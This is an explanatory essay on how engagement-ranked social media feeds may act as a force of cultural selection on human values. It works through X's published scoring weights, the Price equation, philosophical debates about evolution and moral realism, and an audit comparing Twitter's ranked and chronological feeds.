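# How engagement-optimizing recommender systems select among human values

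## Recommender systems, cultural selection and the argument in outline

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as posts on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter), videos on YouTube and TikTok, and films on Netflix. On a social media platform, the stream of items a user scrolls through is called the feed. Most platforms order it mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and replies. Because a few companies run the feeds of billions of people, some researchers treat ranking as a force in cultural evolution. Ideas that hold attention get more exposure, whether or not they are good, and over time they may become more common in what people say, believe and eventually care about.

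In the 2000s, the early Facebook and Twitter feeds showed people posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, and neither service had a button for resharing them. The share and retweet buttons later let posts travel from person to person. Twitter added a ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's main feed depends almost entirely on ranking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who tells this history in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, stresses that real platforms mix all of these designs. Researchers who study the effects of ranking usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

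Ranking matters a good deal even when it only reorders a feed, because users don't see every post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds.

### How a platform makes a feed

Engagement ranking means ordering a feed by how much the system predicts a particular user will engage with each item. The company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public debate, but these aims don't help software choose which of a thousand posts to show one person now, because nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on revenue or contentment months later. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post, by whether the user liked it, watched to the end or scrolled past. Narayanan's essay describes engagement as a proxy for the larger aims, since engaged people tend to come back and see more advertisements.

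Platforms measure engagement differently. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube predicts watch time, so a video the user ignores scores zero and one the user abandons after a minute scores one minute. Before 2012, YouTube predicted clicks instead, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company changed the target. TikTok seems to combine likes, comments and play time, and to give extra weight to videos that people finish.

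X offers the best view of how a recommender works because the company published much of its code in March 2023, while it was still Twitter, and has released newer versions since. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Twitter reported about 1,500 in 2023, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives about 1,700 for the 2025 version. About half come from accounts the user follows, according to X's description of the code. The software finds the rest by modeling users' interests and past interactions.

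A neural network then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on. Twitter's 2023 network had about 48 million parameters and produced ten such probabilities per post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The probabilities are forecasts and can be right or wrong. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

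Twitter published its 2023 weights separately from the code because it adjusts them often. Li and Gao give 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. These weights are out of date, but they can still serve as a worked example. Suppose the system must rank two posts for one user, a gardening guide that the user will probably enjoy and a provocative claim that the user will probably dislike and may want to answer. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the other actions in the formula.

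| Action | Weight (2023) | Guide: probability | Guide: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| Score | | | 0.275 | | 0.705 |

The guide is five times as likely to get a like and four times as likely to get a retweet, but it scores far lower than the provocative post, which gets nearly all of its score from a one-in-twenty chance of a reply. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found a weight of 75 on a reply that the post's author then engages with. If the provocative post's author engages with one reply in five, the probability of that event is 0.01, which adds 0.75 points and more than doubles the post's score.

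If the rest of the table stays the same, the provocation outranks the guide unless the reply weight drops below 2.75. Messing, reading the first version of the published file, put the weight of a plain reply at 27 times that of a retweet, and Twitter replaced that file soon afterwards. Li and Gao report that X's August 2026 weights cut the reply weight to 5.0. At that weight, the guide scores 0.19 and the provocation 0.28. In Li and Gao's own reconstruction of the system, switching to the 2026 weights barely changed the order of posts (a rank correlation of 0.995).

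A heavy weight on replies doesn't necessarily favour provocation, though, since people also reply to ask a question or to thank someone. Li and Gao class replies as considered responses because writing one takes more effort than clicking. In their collection of tweets from the 2024 election, they compared tweets with equal total engagement and found that replies made up 33.0 percent of the replies, retweets and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4 percent on tweets linking to high-credibility ones. They object to adding reactions together, because in a sum any reaction can replace any other at a fixed ratio, so a post can rank highly on quick clicks alone or, as in the table, on replies alone.

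After scoring, the software removes posts that the user has already seen, that are too old or that a classifier has flagged as unsafe, and it mixes in advertisements. It also adjusts some scores. The 2025 code multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by a default factor of 0.75. This would lower the provocative post's score to about 0.53 if it came from such an account, still above the guide's score. In 2023 the software multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that this does not necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how people respond once they see the post.

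Outsiders know the overall structure of this process much better than its settings. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Inspection is harder still because the code uses X's own language model, Grok, for part of the moderation, labelling and ranking of posts, and the company has not released Grok's prompts or weights.

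### What people do and what they say they want

Engagement is evidence of revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two often agree, but they can differ, for example when someone who says they want to read less about celebrity quarrels opens every story about them.

Not all engagement is equally far from what people would say. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave out dwell time, the pause of a user over a post, since people pause over plenty of things they would never choose to share. He also welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback such as the "not interested" button, which lets a bit of stated preference into a system that otherwise runs on behaviour. The weight is large. By the reading of Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's commentary on the company's code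 releases, the penalty on a predicted "not interested" went from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, against 0.708 points for a like. A penalty of 43 points would cancel the provocative post's whole lead in the table if the model thought this user just one percentage point likelier to dismiss it than to dismiss the guide. (The 2023 and 2026 weights may not share a scale, so this is only a rough gauge.)

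### Ranking as cultural selection

The claim that feeds shape culture uses terms from the study of cultural evolution. *Machine culture*, a 2023 paper by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, defines culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from others. In this account, culture evolves because it has three properties that Darwin's theory also requires of living things. Variation means that different cultural traits exist in a population. Transmission means that traits pass from one person to another through teaching or imitation. Selection means that some traits become more common than others because people adopt them at different rates. In the paper's examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder from China brought new variation, the printing press changed transmission, and the Renaissance taste for classical ideals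 changed selection.

A cultural variant is any idea, practice, norm or piece of content that can spread from person to person, such as a joke format, a diet or a rule about how to treat strangers. Cultural selection is the change in how common variants are that occurs because some spread or persist better than others. The selection criterion is the property that determines which variants spread or persist, which in a feed is mainly predicted engagement.

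Brinkmann and colleagues hold that recommender systems affect selection and transmission but add no variation of their own, a role they give to generative systems such as image generators. Recommenders affect transmission partly by suggesting whom to follow, which changes the network through which ideas spread. On Twitter, those suggestions disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already the most popular. People have long copied what is popular and copied others like themselves, and recommenders select in much the same way when they rank by popularity and match users with similar histories. Recommenders also influence variation indirectly, because creators learn what the ranking spreads and make more of it, so the feed acts as a selection environment for creators.

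A variant can become more or less common by chance, which biologists call drift, as well as by selection. Drift happens in culture too, and there is a lot of it in feeds. Narayanan cites a 2016 attempt to predict retweets from a tweet's content and its author's record, in which the best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than a model that ignored the content. He also reports that an account's most viewed TikTok video has, on average, 64 times the views of its median one. One viral post is therefore poor evidence of what a ranking favours. Selection appears as a bias across very many posts, where the effects of chance average out.

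### Content, attitudes and values

Using the word "values" loosely can hide an unsupported step in the argument, from a change in content or attitudes to a change in values. A video that mocks a politician is content. A viewer's low opinion of the politician is an attitude, which is an opinion on a particular issue, person or group and can change within weeks. The importance the viewer gives to tolerance, security or pleasure is a value, which is a lasting, general priority that affects many attitudes. Angry content can fill a feed without changing its readers' attitudes, and attitudes can change a lot without any change in values.

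Psychologists usually measure values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme. His 1992 theory had ten basic values, and a 2012 revision with several colleagues divided the same range of values into 19. The 19 are self-direction in thought and in action, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power over people and over resources, face (one's public image), personal and societal security, tradition, conformity to rules and to other people's expectations, humility, benevolence as dependability and as caring, and universalism as concern for all people, concern for nature, and tolerance. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

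The questionnaire describes a series of people by what matters to them, and respondents rate how much each one resembles themselves. Nearly everybody considers nearly all 19 values important, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each answer to see which values that person puts ahead of others. A shift in values, measured this way, is a change in the order of someone's priorities. Researchers can also use the 19 values to label what posts express, but this measures the posts' content, and readers may hold quite different values.

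### The argument in six premises

Several parts of the argument come from Brinkmann and colleagues, who write that platforms often design their algorithms to increase engagement for profit, and that this can promote emotionally and morally charged material. They add that greater exposure to this material may then affect what people learn from one another, for instance by leading them to overestimate how much others approve of moral outrage. They also think designers could use the same algorithms to promote mutual understanding. The full argument goes further and runs as follows.

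1. Ranking selects by engagement. Platforms give more exposure to items that their models expect to draw clicks, watch time and replies, and less to the others.
2. Engagement is a poor guide to goodness. What holds attention may be false, cruel or bad for the person watching, and the score does not register the difference.
3. Creators and audiences adapt. Creators make more of what the ranking spreads, and audiences come to expect it, imitate it and pass it on.
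4. Attitudes follow, and then values. People who live among the selected content change their opinions first and their general priorities later.
5. The process is faster than older cultural change. Families, schools, churches and books pass culture on over years or generations, whereas a platform reorders its feeds every time somebody opens the app.
6. More capable AI strengthens it. Better models predict attention more accurately, and they can also produce content to fit.

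If all six hold, people will increasingly live by values that are good at getting attention, and nothing in the process will select for values that are good in any other way.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Ranking might matter less than it appears to, if people would find much the same material through search or the accounts they follow. Engagement might track quality well enough that selecting for it does little harm, or it might do so for music and recipes but not for politics. Creators might try to maximize the score while audiences treat the result as entertainment and don't change their behavior. Attitudes might change while the values people got from their upbringing stay the same. The claim about speed could be true of jokes and slogans, which come and go in days, but false of values. An AI model that predicts attention better might also be better at predicting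 what a person would endorse on reflection, and a company could choose to rank by that.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If premise 6 is false, there is still a complaint about the feeds that exist today, and if premise 5 is false, the same thing happens, only slowly. Premise 4 matters more than either because it connects content to attitudes and then to values. Without it, the first three premises could all be true and support only a complaint about the quality of what is online, not a conclusion about what people care about.

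## What it means for selection to be indifferent to goodness

The second premise, that engagement is a poor guide to goodness, could mean two things. Engagement might be unrelated to goodness, in which case ranking more strictly by engagement doesn't make the average post people see any worse. Or the most engaging posts might tend to be worse than the rest, in which case stricter ranking does make the average post worse. An equation from evolutionary biology helps distinguish these cases, and it also separates the effect of ranking from the effect of people changing ideas as they pass them on.

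### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in the early 1970s. It divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any trait that items have in varying degrees, such as how good a post is, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation of items to the next. An item's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term, Cov(w, z), is selection, the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if better items tend to leave more copies, negative if worse items do, and zero if there is no such tendency. In the second term, Δz is the difference in z between an item and its copies, and E is an average over all items, weighted by how many copies each leaves. Biologists call this term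 transmission, and it covers every change that people make while copying.

Suppose four posts give advice on back pain, and a doctor scores each from 0 to 10 for how much good it does. Users then write ten new posts based on these four.

| Post | Goodness (z) | Copies (w) | Change in copying (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The average goodness is 5 and the average number of copies is 2.5. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives a selection term of −1. If everyone had copied exactly, the average goodness would have dropped from 5 to 4. But the people who copied post A left out its most dangerous tip, which raised the goodness of their four versions from 2 to 4. So w × Δz is 8 for post A and 0 for the others, an average of 2, and dividing by 2.5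 gives a transmission term of +0.8. The total change is −0.2, which matches the drop from 5 to the ten new posts' average of 4.8.

Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation is true by definition. It does not predict anything about the next round of copying. Critics have compared it to a footballer's answer that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. The equation is useful because it defines selection in general, as the covariance between a trait and success in leaving copies, whether of genes or of posts.

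For genes, the transmission term is usually about zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that culture differs because people forget, simplify and improve what they pass on, and do so in consistent directions. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner picking up a style from five singers in the previous generation. Songs grew simpler in all three versions of the simulation, along almost identical curves. In one version, singers of simple songs attracted more learners, which is selection. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified the parts they couldn't remember. In the last, singers of complicated songs had the most prestige and pupils, so selection favoured complexity, but songs still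 grew simpler because the pupils' lapses outweighed selection.

So if posts on a platform get worse over the years, that doesn't show that ranking made them worse. Ranking acts on the first term. The second term includes the changes creators make to what they copy to suit the ranking, as in the third premise, and all the changes people would make without any ranking. These changes can also make posts better, as when users dropped the dangerous tip.

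*Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, which Nettle wrote with El Mouden, André and colleagues, built a framework for cultural fitness on the equation. Nettle now doubts that anybody can measure w for much of culture. When two people argue by email, for example, they influence each other, and neither is the other's ancestor. Ancestry is easier to trace in feeds than in conversation, because a retweet records who copied whom. But a user who absorbs an idea from fifty posts and repeats it a month later leaves no such record, and many opinions probably spread that way.

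### Indifferent, opposed and aligned

Suppose that engagement and goodness together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across the posts a feed could show, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to +1. A post one standard deviation above average in engagement is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in goodness. The feed shows only the posts with the highest engagement, and selection intensity is how far these exceed the average in engagement. It follows that:

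average goodness of the selected posts = ρ × selection intensity

This is the selection term of the Price equation in the simple case where each selected post counts once, the others count zero, and posts are copied unchanged. Animal breeders reason in the same way when they can only estimate an animal's genetic merit. Groen Kennisnet's *9.6 Selection response*, part of an online breeding text, gives the expected improvement as the selection intensity times the accuracy of the estimate times the standard deviation of the genetic trait, where the accuracy is a correlation. The intensities below come from Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*.

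| Posts selected | Selection intensity | Goodness if ρ = −0.2 | Goodness if ρ = 0 | Goodness if ρ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.755 | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | −0.53 | 0 | +0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.367 | −0.67 | 0 | +0.67 |

For scale, a user who reads the first 15 of the 1,500 candidates that Twitter described in 2023 sees the top 1 percent.

When ρ = 0, selection is indifferent to goodness, meaning that the selected posts are as good on average as posts drawn at random, however strict the selection. An editor who could pick the top 1 percent by goodness itself would get an average of +2.67, so the feed misses an opportunity, but it does not get worse as selection gets stricter. Stricter selection magnifies harm only if ρ is negative, and it magnifies benefit by the same amount if ρ is positive. Anyone who claims that better engagement prediction will degrade what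 people see therefore needs evidence that ρ is negative. It isn't enough to show that the platform doesn't measure goodness, because the absence of a goodness term in X's formula is compatible with every column of the table.

The effects are also smaller than the word "optimization" might suggest. Selecting one post in a thousand instead of one in ten doesn't quite double the selection intensity. At ρ = −0.2 and the strictest cut-off, the average selected post is worse than about three-quarters of the candidates. But with the same correlation, about three in ten of the top 1 percent would still be better than the average candidate. A user of such a feed would find plenty to like and might not notice anything wrong.

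A single correlation for a whole platform can mislead, too. If half the posts were recipes with ρ = +0.2 and half were about politics with ρ = −0.2, and both kinds were equally engaging, the overall correlation would be zero. The top 1 percent would then contain unusually good recipes and unusually bad politics, and stricter selection would make each more so. (The calculation also assumes that the correlation among ordinary posts holds at the extremes, which it may not under strong optimization.)

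### What goodness could mean, and what it takes to track it

So far, goodness has meant a score given by a doctor. Outside examples like this one, people use the word in different senses. It can mean moral truth, the facts about right and wrong that would hold whatever anybody thought. It can mean what people would endorse on reflection if they knew the relevant facts. It can also mean well-being, or how well people's lives go for them. A film about a famine may ruin a viewer's evening even though the viewer is glad to have seen it, so engagement could correlate negatively with goodness in one sense and positively in another.

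Whichever sense of "good" is meant, a process can produce good results without tracking goodness. It tracks goodness if it selects things partly because they are good, so that if different things were good, it would select those instead. Otherwise, its selections only happen to be good. Suppose two recommenders both promote videos of exercises that help with back pain. One ranks videos by whether viewers say a month later that their backs feel better. The other ranks by watch time, and promotes the helpful videos because they happen to have the best presenters. The two produce the same feed until a gifted presenter starts selling a useless treatment. The watch-time recommender will then promote the new videos and the other will drop them, even though the correlation between score and goodness may have been the same for both beforehand.

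Selection tracks goodness only if facts about goodness affect what gets selected. If goodness means well-being, later reports from the people affected could provide those facts. If it means reflective endorsement, people need arguments and a chance to change their minds. If it means moral truth, it is much harder to say how the facts would affect selection.

### Street's dilemma

Philosophers have argued for two decades about natural selection, which shaped human values and in which moral truth seems to play no part. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses it to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes they would have on reflection.

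Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. A creature that treated kinship as a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. Selection therefore favoured basic tendencies such as protecting one's young and returning favours, and people's considered judgements grew out of these. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that aren't their own, people would probably judge infanticide very differently.

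A realist has to explain how this history relates to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, natural selection pushed human values around as wind and tides push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda, and only a fluke could have brought those values to the right place. Most of what people believe about value would then probably be false, which Street finds far-fetched. The realist can instead claim that natural selection tracked the truth, because ancestors who grasped what was really good had more surviving children. Street considers this poor science. Parents who believed they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, and adding that the belief was true explains nothing further. This simpler account also covers the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse, which is harder to explain as truth-tracking because many people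 now think it false that outsiders deserve less.

If predicted engagement takes the place of reproductive success, the case against tracking gets stronger. The published formula explains a post's high ranking by its chances of getting likes, replies and so on, without any need to add that the post expressed a moral truth. But the sceptical part of the argument transfers less easily, because it requires an influence that has saturated human values from the beginning, and it is still unclear whether feeds have changed people's values at all.

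Some of Street's critics dispute the premises. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* challenges the evolutionary hypotheses, and Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. Skarsaune's reply in *Darwin and Moral Realism* is more useful for thinking about feeds. Skarsaune accepts that tracking is implausible but denies that realists need it. Natural selection made people enjoy food, social standing and their children's welfare, and people came to value these things because they enjoyed them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad, then selection also made these things good for them. Skarsaune calls this match between what people value and what is good for them a pre-established harmony. If pleasure is not usually good, then many or most beliefs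 about value are false anyway, and a realist can accept that.

The reply describes a process that selects without regard to goodness but still produces good results, and not by luck. A defender of engagement ranking could argue similarly that people engage with what they enjoy, that enjoyment is mostly good for them, and that an engaging feed is therefore mostly good for them. This argument works fairly well for music or gardening videos, but less well when people engage without enjoyment, such as when they reply to a post because it infuriates them. Skarsaune's premise also covers only what is good for the person who feels the pleasure, and many people enjoy watching someone else being humiliated.

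### Why older culture may have stayed close to welfare

Cultural variants spread for reasons other than goodness long before recommender feeds existed, yet much of what people inherited from their ancestors is useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper about how AI could erode human influence over society, offers an explanation. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them, much as parasites and helpful microbes need a host. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes helped the communities that had them, and often spread because those communities flourished. Harmful variants also spread, by exploiting people's weaknesses or by coercion, but the damage was limited because a practice that crippled its community tended to disappear when the community lost out to its rivals.

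Kulveit and colleagues concede that this protection was far from perfect, and history supports them. *Testing Moral Progress*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a list by the philosopher Michael Huemer of matters on which mainstream views of earlier centuries now shock readers, including slavery, torture and colonization. Slavery lasted from the ancient world to nineteenth-century Brazil without bringing down most of the states that allowed it, and some of them grew rich on it. The practice was kept going by the success of people other than those who suffered from it. Conquest fits the theory even less well, because competition between communities rewarded it.

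Foot-binding differs because it harmed the community's own daughters. Chinese families practised it for most of a thousand years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that lasting harmful practices usually bring some benefit. Here the benefit was marriage, since a family that stopped on its own would have hurt its daughter's prospects. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has argued that the custom collapsed so quickly around 1900 because reformers got parents to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. People noticed the harm and coordinated to end it, without a rival community having to outcompete them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of deliberate steering as a separate source of protection, alongside education and public criticism.

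The limit protects welfare only as far as a community's survival requires. In terms of the table, the correlation is probably strongly positive for catastrophic harms, close to zero for harms that a strong community can absorb, and negative for some harms to outsiders. The limit is also weaker when culture spreads outside families. Nettle points out that cultural selection can lower a population's reproduction if the most influential people have fewer children, as may happen where careers compete with families. A variant doesn't need its hosts to have children if it can recruit other people's. Celibate religious orders have lasted many centuries this way, and a feed passes nearly everything between unrelated people.

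None of this protects much against a feed that leaves its users slightly angrier or lonelier, because no community will collapse over it soon enough to matter. Competition is a commercial version of the same check, since users might leave a platform that made them miserable, but people also stay where their friends are. Hanson worries that the older check of community collapse has weakened everywhere as the world's cultures merge, leaving norms to drift. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this check would fail once AI systems could carry culture without people.

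### Whether dispersed processes can find what is good

The economist Friedrich Hayek took a more hopeful view of cultural selection. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) argues that rules about property, honesty and contracts spread because the groups that followed them prospered, grew and attracted outsiders, although nobody had designed the rules and few people understood what they were for. On this view, trial and error across many groups can use more knowledge than any planner has, much as market prices do. But Hayek noted that cockroaches have survived too, and didn't claim that whatever survives is good.

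Feeds resemble this process less than they might seem to. In Hayek's account, groups live with the results of their own rules, so a bad rule eventually harms the people who follow it. But the author of a popular post about back pain doesn't suffer if readers' backs get worse. There are also fewer separate experiments, because one company chooses the weights for everyone on its platform. This makes a feed look rather like the central planning that Hayek opposed.

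Research on moral opinions by Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues, published in 2019, provides better evidence that a dispersed process can track something worthwhile. They found, in 44 years of American polling, that opinion moved towards the positions with better arguments from harm and fairness, and that it moved faster when the advantage was bigger. Support for gay rights is an example. Liberals and conservatives moved in the same direction. The researchers propose that this happens because people on both sides accept arguments about harm and fairness, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty or purity persuade mostly conservatives. If harm and fairness are a large part of what makes a position good or bad, this process does track goodness, because a position that did more harm would face better arguments against it.

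But this mechanism depends on people hearing the arguments. Nettle gives the example of populist policies that appeal to people at first but lose their appeal when people discuss them, and thinks that whether they spread depends on the ratio of reasoned conversation to sound bites in a network. Most of the polling predates ranked feeds. A feed that favoured sound bites could weaken the mechanism, and one that favoured long exchanges between people who disagree might strengthen it.

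Whether such a trend leads towards moral truth is a separate dispute. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, holds that values have become more liberal throughout history because liberalism is objectively correct and people are discovering this. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers that the historical record fits better with there being no such independent truths to discover. The polling can't settle this, since people could be responding to arguments they find convincing whether or not such truths exist. It does support the claim that opinion tracks something like reflective endorsement, which may be enough for a complaint about feeds.

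A simulation gives some reason to think that recommenders and dispersed learning work best together. Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, modelled 100 people who build up skills level by level. At each step, a person either tries to copy the most successful neighbour in their social network or takes a recommendation for the next level. If that fails, the person tries to invent something, which takes more effort and fails about half the time. Some mix of the two ways of learning always gave a higher average payoff than relying wholly on neighbours or wholly on the recommender. The payoff was highest when people had one neighbour on average and used the recommender for about 70 percent of their attempts to learn.

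The recommender in this model knows the true payoff of every invention and recommends the best one available, so its ρ is 1. The simulation therefore can't show that engagement ranking finds good ideas, but it does show a problem that would remain even if ranking were perfectly aligned with goodness. The more people used the recommender, the fewer different things they invented. Up to a point, the wider sharing of good inventions more than made up for the lost variety. Beyond that point, the average payoff fell, even though people kept reaching higher skill levels. In one variant, people copied a neighbour at random. This was a poor strategy by itself, but with heavy use of the recommender it gave higher payoffs than copying the most successful, because failed attempts at copying pushed people to invent and the recommender then spread the results.

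### Judging culture by values that came from culture

Anyone who calls the effects of feeds bad is judging them by values that came from families, schools and, by now, feeds. If these values came from culture, it is hard to see how people could use them to judge culture fairly. Street raises the same difficulty about natural selection. People can't step outside all their values to inspect them. They can only test some against others, and if all of them came from a process unrelated to the truth, this is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* also rejects the idea that realists could find an independent foundation for moral reflection.

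But this difficulty concerns truths that hold independently of everyone's attitudes. Street rejects such truths and prefers the kind of view on which what people have reason to do depends on what they would value on reflection. On that view, the origin of people's values doesn't disqualify those values, but there is a different problem, which Street illustrates with a woman called Ann. On one theory, what is good for Ann is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If her attitudes change enough, what is good for her changes too. So a recommender that led Ann to want what it shows her could pass the test of reflective endorsement by changing what she would endorse.

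One response is to use the values people have today as the standard. Street considers a similar move and objects that two communities that each define "good" by their own attitudes would be talking past each other. It seems more promising to require that people still endorse a value after learning how they acquired it. Street thinks something has to change when reflective people discover an outside influence on their judgements. Someone who learns that they came to despise the next town because a formula gave extra points to angry replies might well want to reconsider.

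The objection is also weaker against feeds than against natural selection, because feeds are recent and have at most partly shaped people's values. People can judge feeds by values they acquired elsewhere, and can ask others who hardly use them. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that even if culture largely determines what people want, we can still study how different cultural patterns affect their welfare. Judging feeds by independent values will get harder if the fourth premise is true, because the longer feeds shape people's values, the fewer values will be free of their influence.

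## What engagement ranking amplifies

To study whether engagement and goodness are negatively correlated, researchers can compare the posts that a ranked feed shows a person with those the person would otherwise have seen, and ask what each set contains and which the person would rather have. This avoids having to score all of a platform's posts for goodness, which nobody can do. Amplification is the extra exposure that a post gets from ranking, relative to a baseline such as the chronological feed.

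### Why some posts hold attention

The social psychologist William Brady and several colleagues propose that feeds amplify information people are already strongly inclined to learn from, namely information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. In the Scientific American article *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady explains why this inclination was once useful. Prestigious people were successful, so copying them was an efficient way to learn. People who noticed others breaking moral rules could punish the rule-breakers, which kept the community cooperating.

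The same habits work less well in a feed. Members of a small group know roughly who deserves their reputation, but people can fake prestige on social media. A small group also has a limited number of scandals, while a feed can draw on the misdeeds of millions of strangers. If outrage holds attention, users will see a steady supply of wrongdoing that they can do nothing about. Learning from others helps people cooperate and solve problems, whereas platforms design their ranking to increase engagement. Brady and colleagues call this mismatch functional misalignment, and they think one consequence is that people overestimate how far apart political groups are.

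It is hard to test this theory by counting likes and shares, since emotional posts may get more engagement only because people choose to follow accounts that post them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with YouTube in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

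### What Twitter's ranking added in 2023

Milli and colleagues designed an audit that accounts for whom people follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets of each user's ranked feed while an overlay hid them from the user. Meanwhile, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets, usually about 20, in random order.

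For every tweet, users said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

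| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
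| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68 percent of chronological ones. That difference is noticeable, but the two feeds would still overlap a lot. The language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets' content, and its ratings showed the same pattern. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, both pleasant and unpleasant.

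The last two rows are the most relevant to the second premise, if goodness means what people endorse when asked. Ranking did slightly better than chronological order for tweets in general and worse for political ones, much like the earlier example of a platform with good recipes and bad politics. A rough calculation suggests that both relationships are weak. Choosing ten tweets from about 1,500 candidates is a little stricter than choosing the top 1 percent, which has a selection intensity of 2.665. If the chronological tweets were typical of the candidates, the correlation between Twitter's score and users' stated preferences would be about 0.06 ÷ 2.665, or 0.02, for all tweets and −0.07 for political ones. The correlation between the score and expressed anger would be stronger, at 0.18. About half the candidates came from accounts the user didn't follow, so the true figures could be quite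 different.

The ranked feed did hold people's attention. Twitter's own experiments had found that they spent more time on the platform with it than with the chronological feed.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent), and more of them were Democrats (56 percent, compared with 43 percent). The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and the accounts they follow may have learned to write posts that rank well. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit may understate what ranking has done over the years.

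### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

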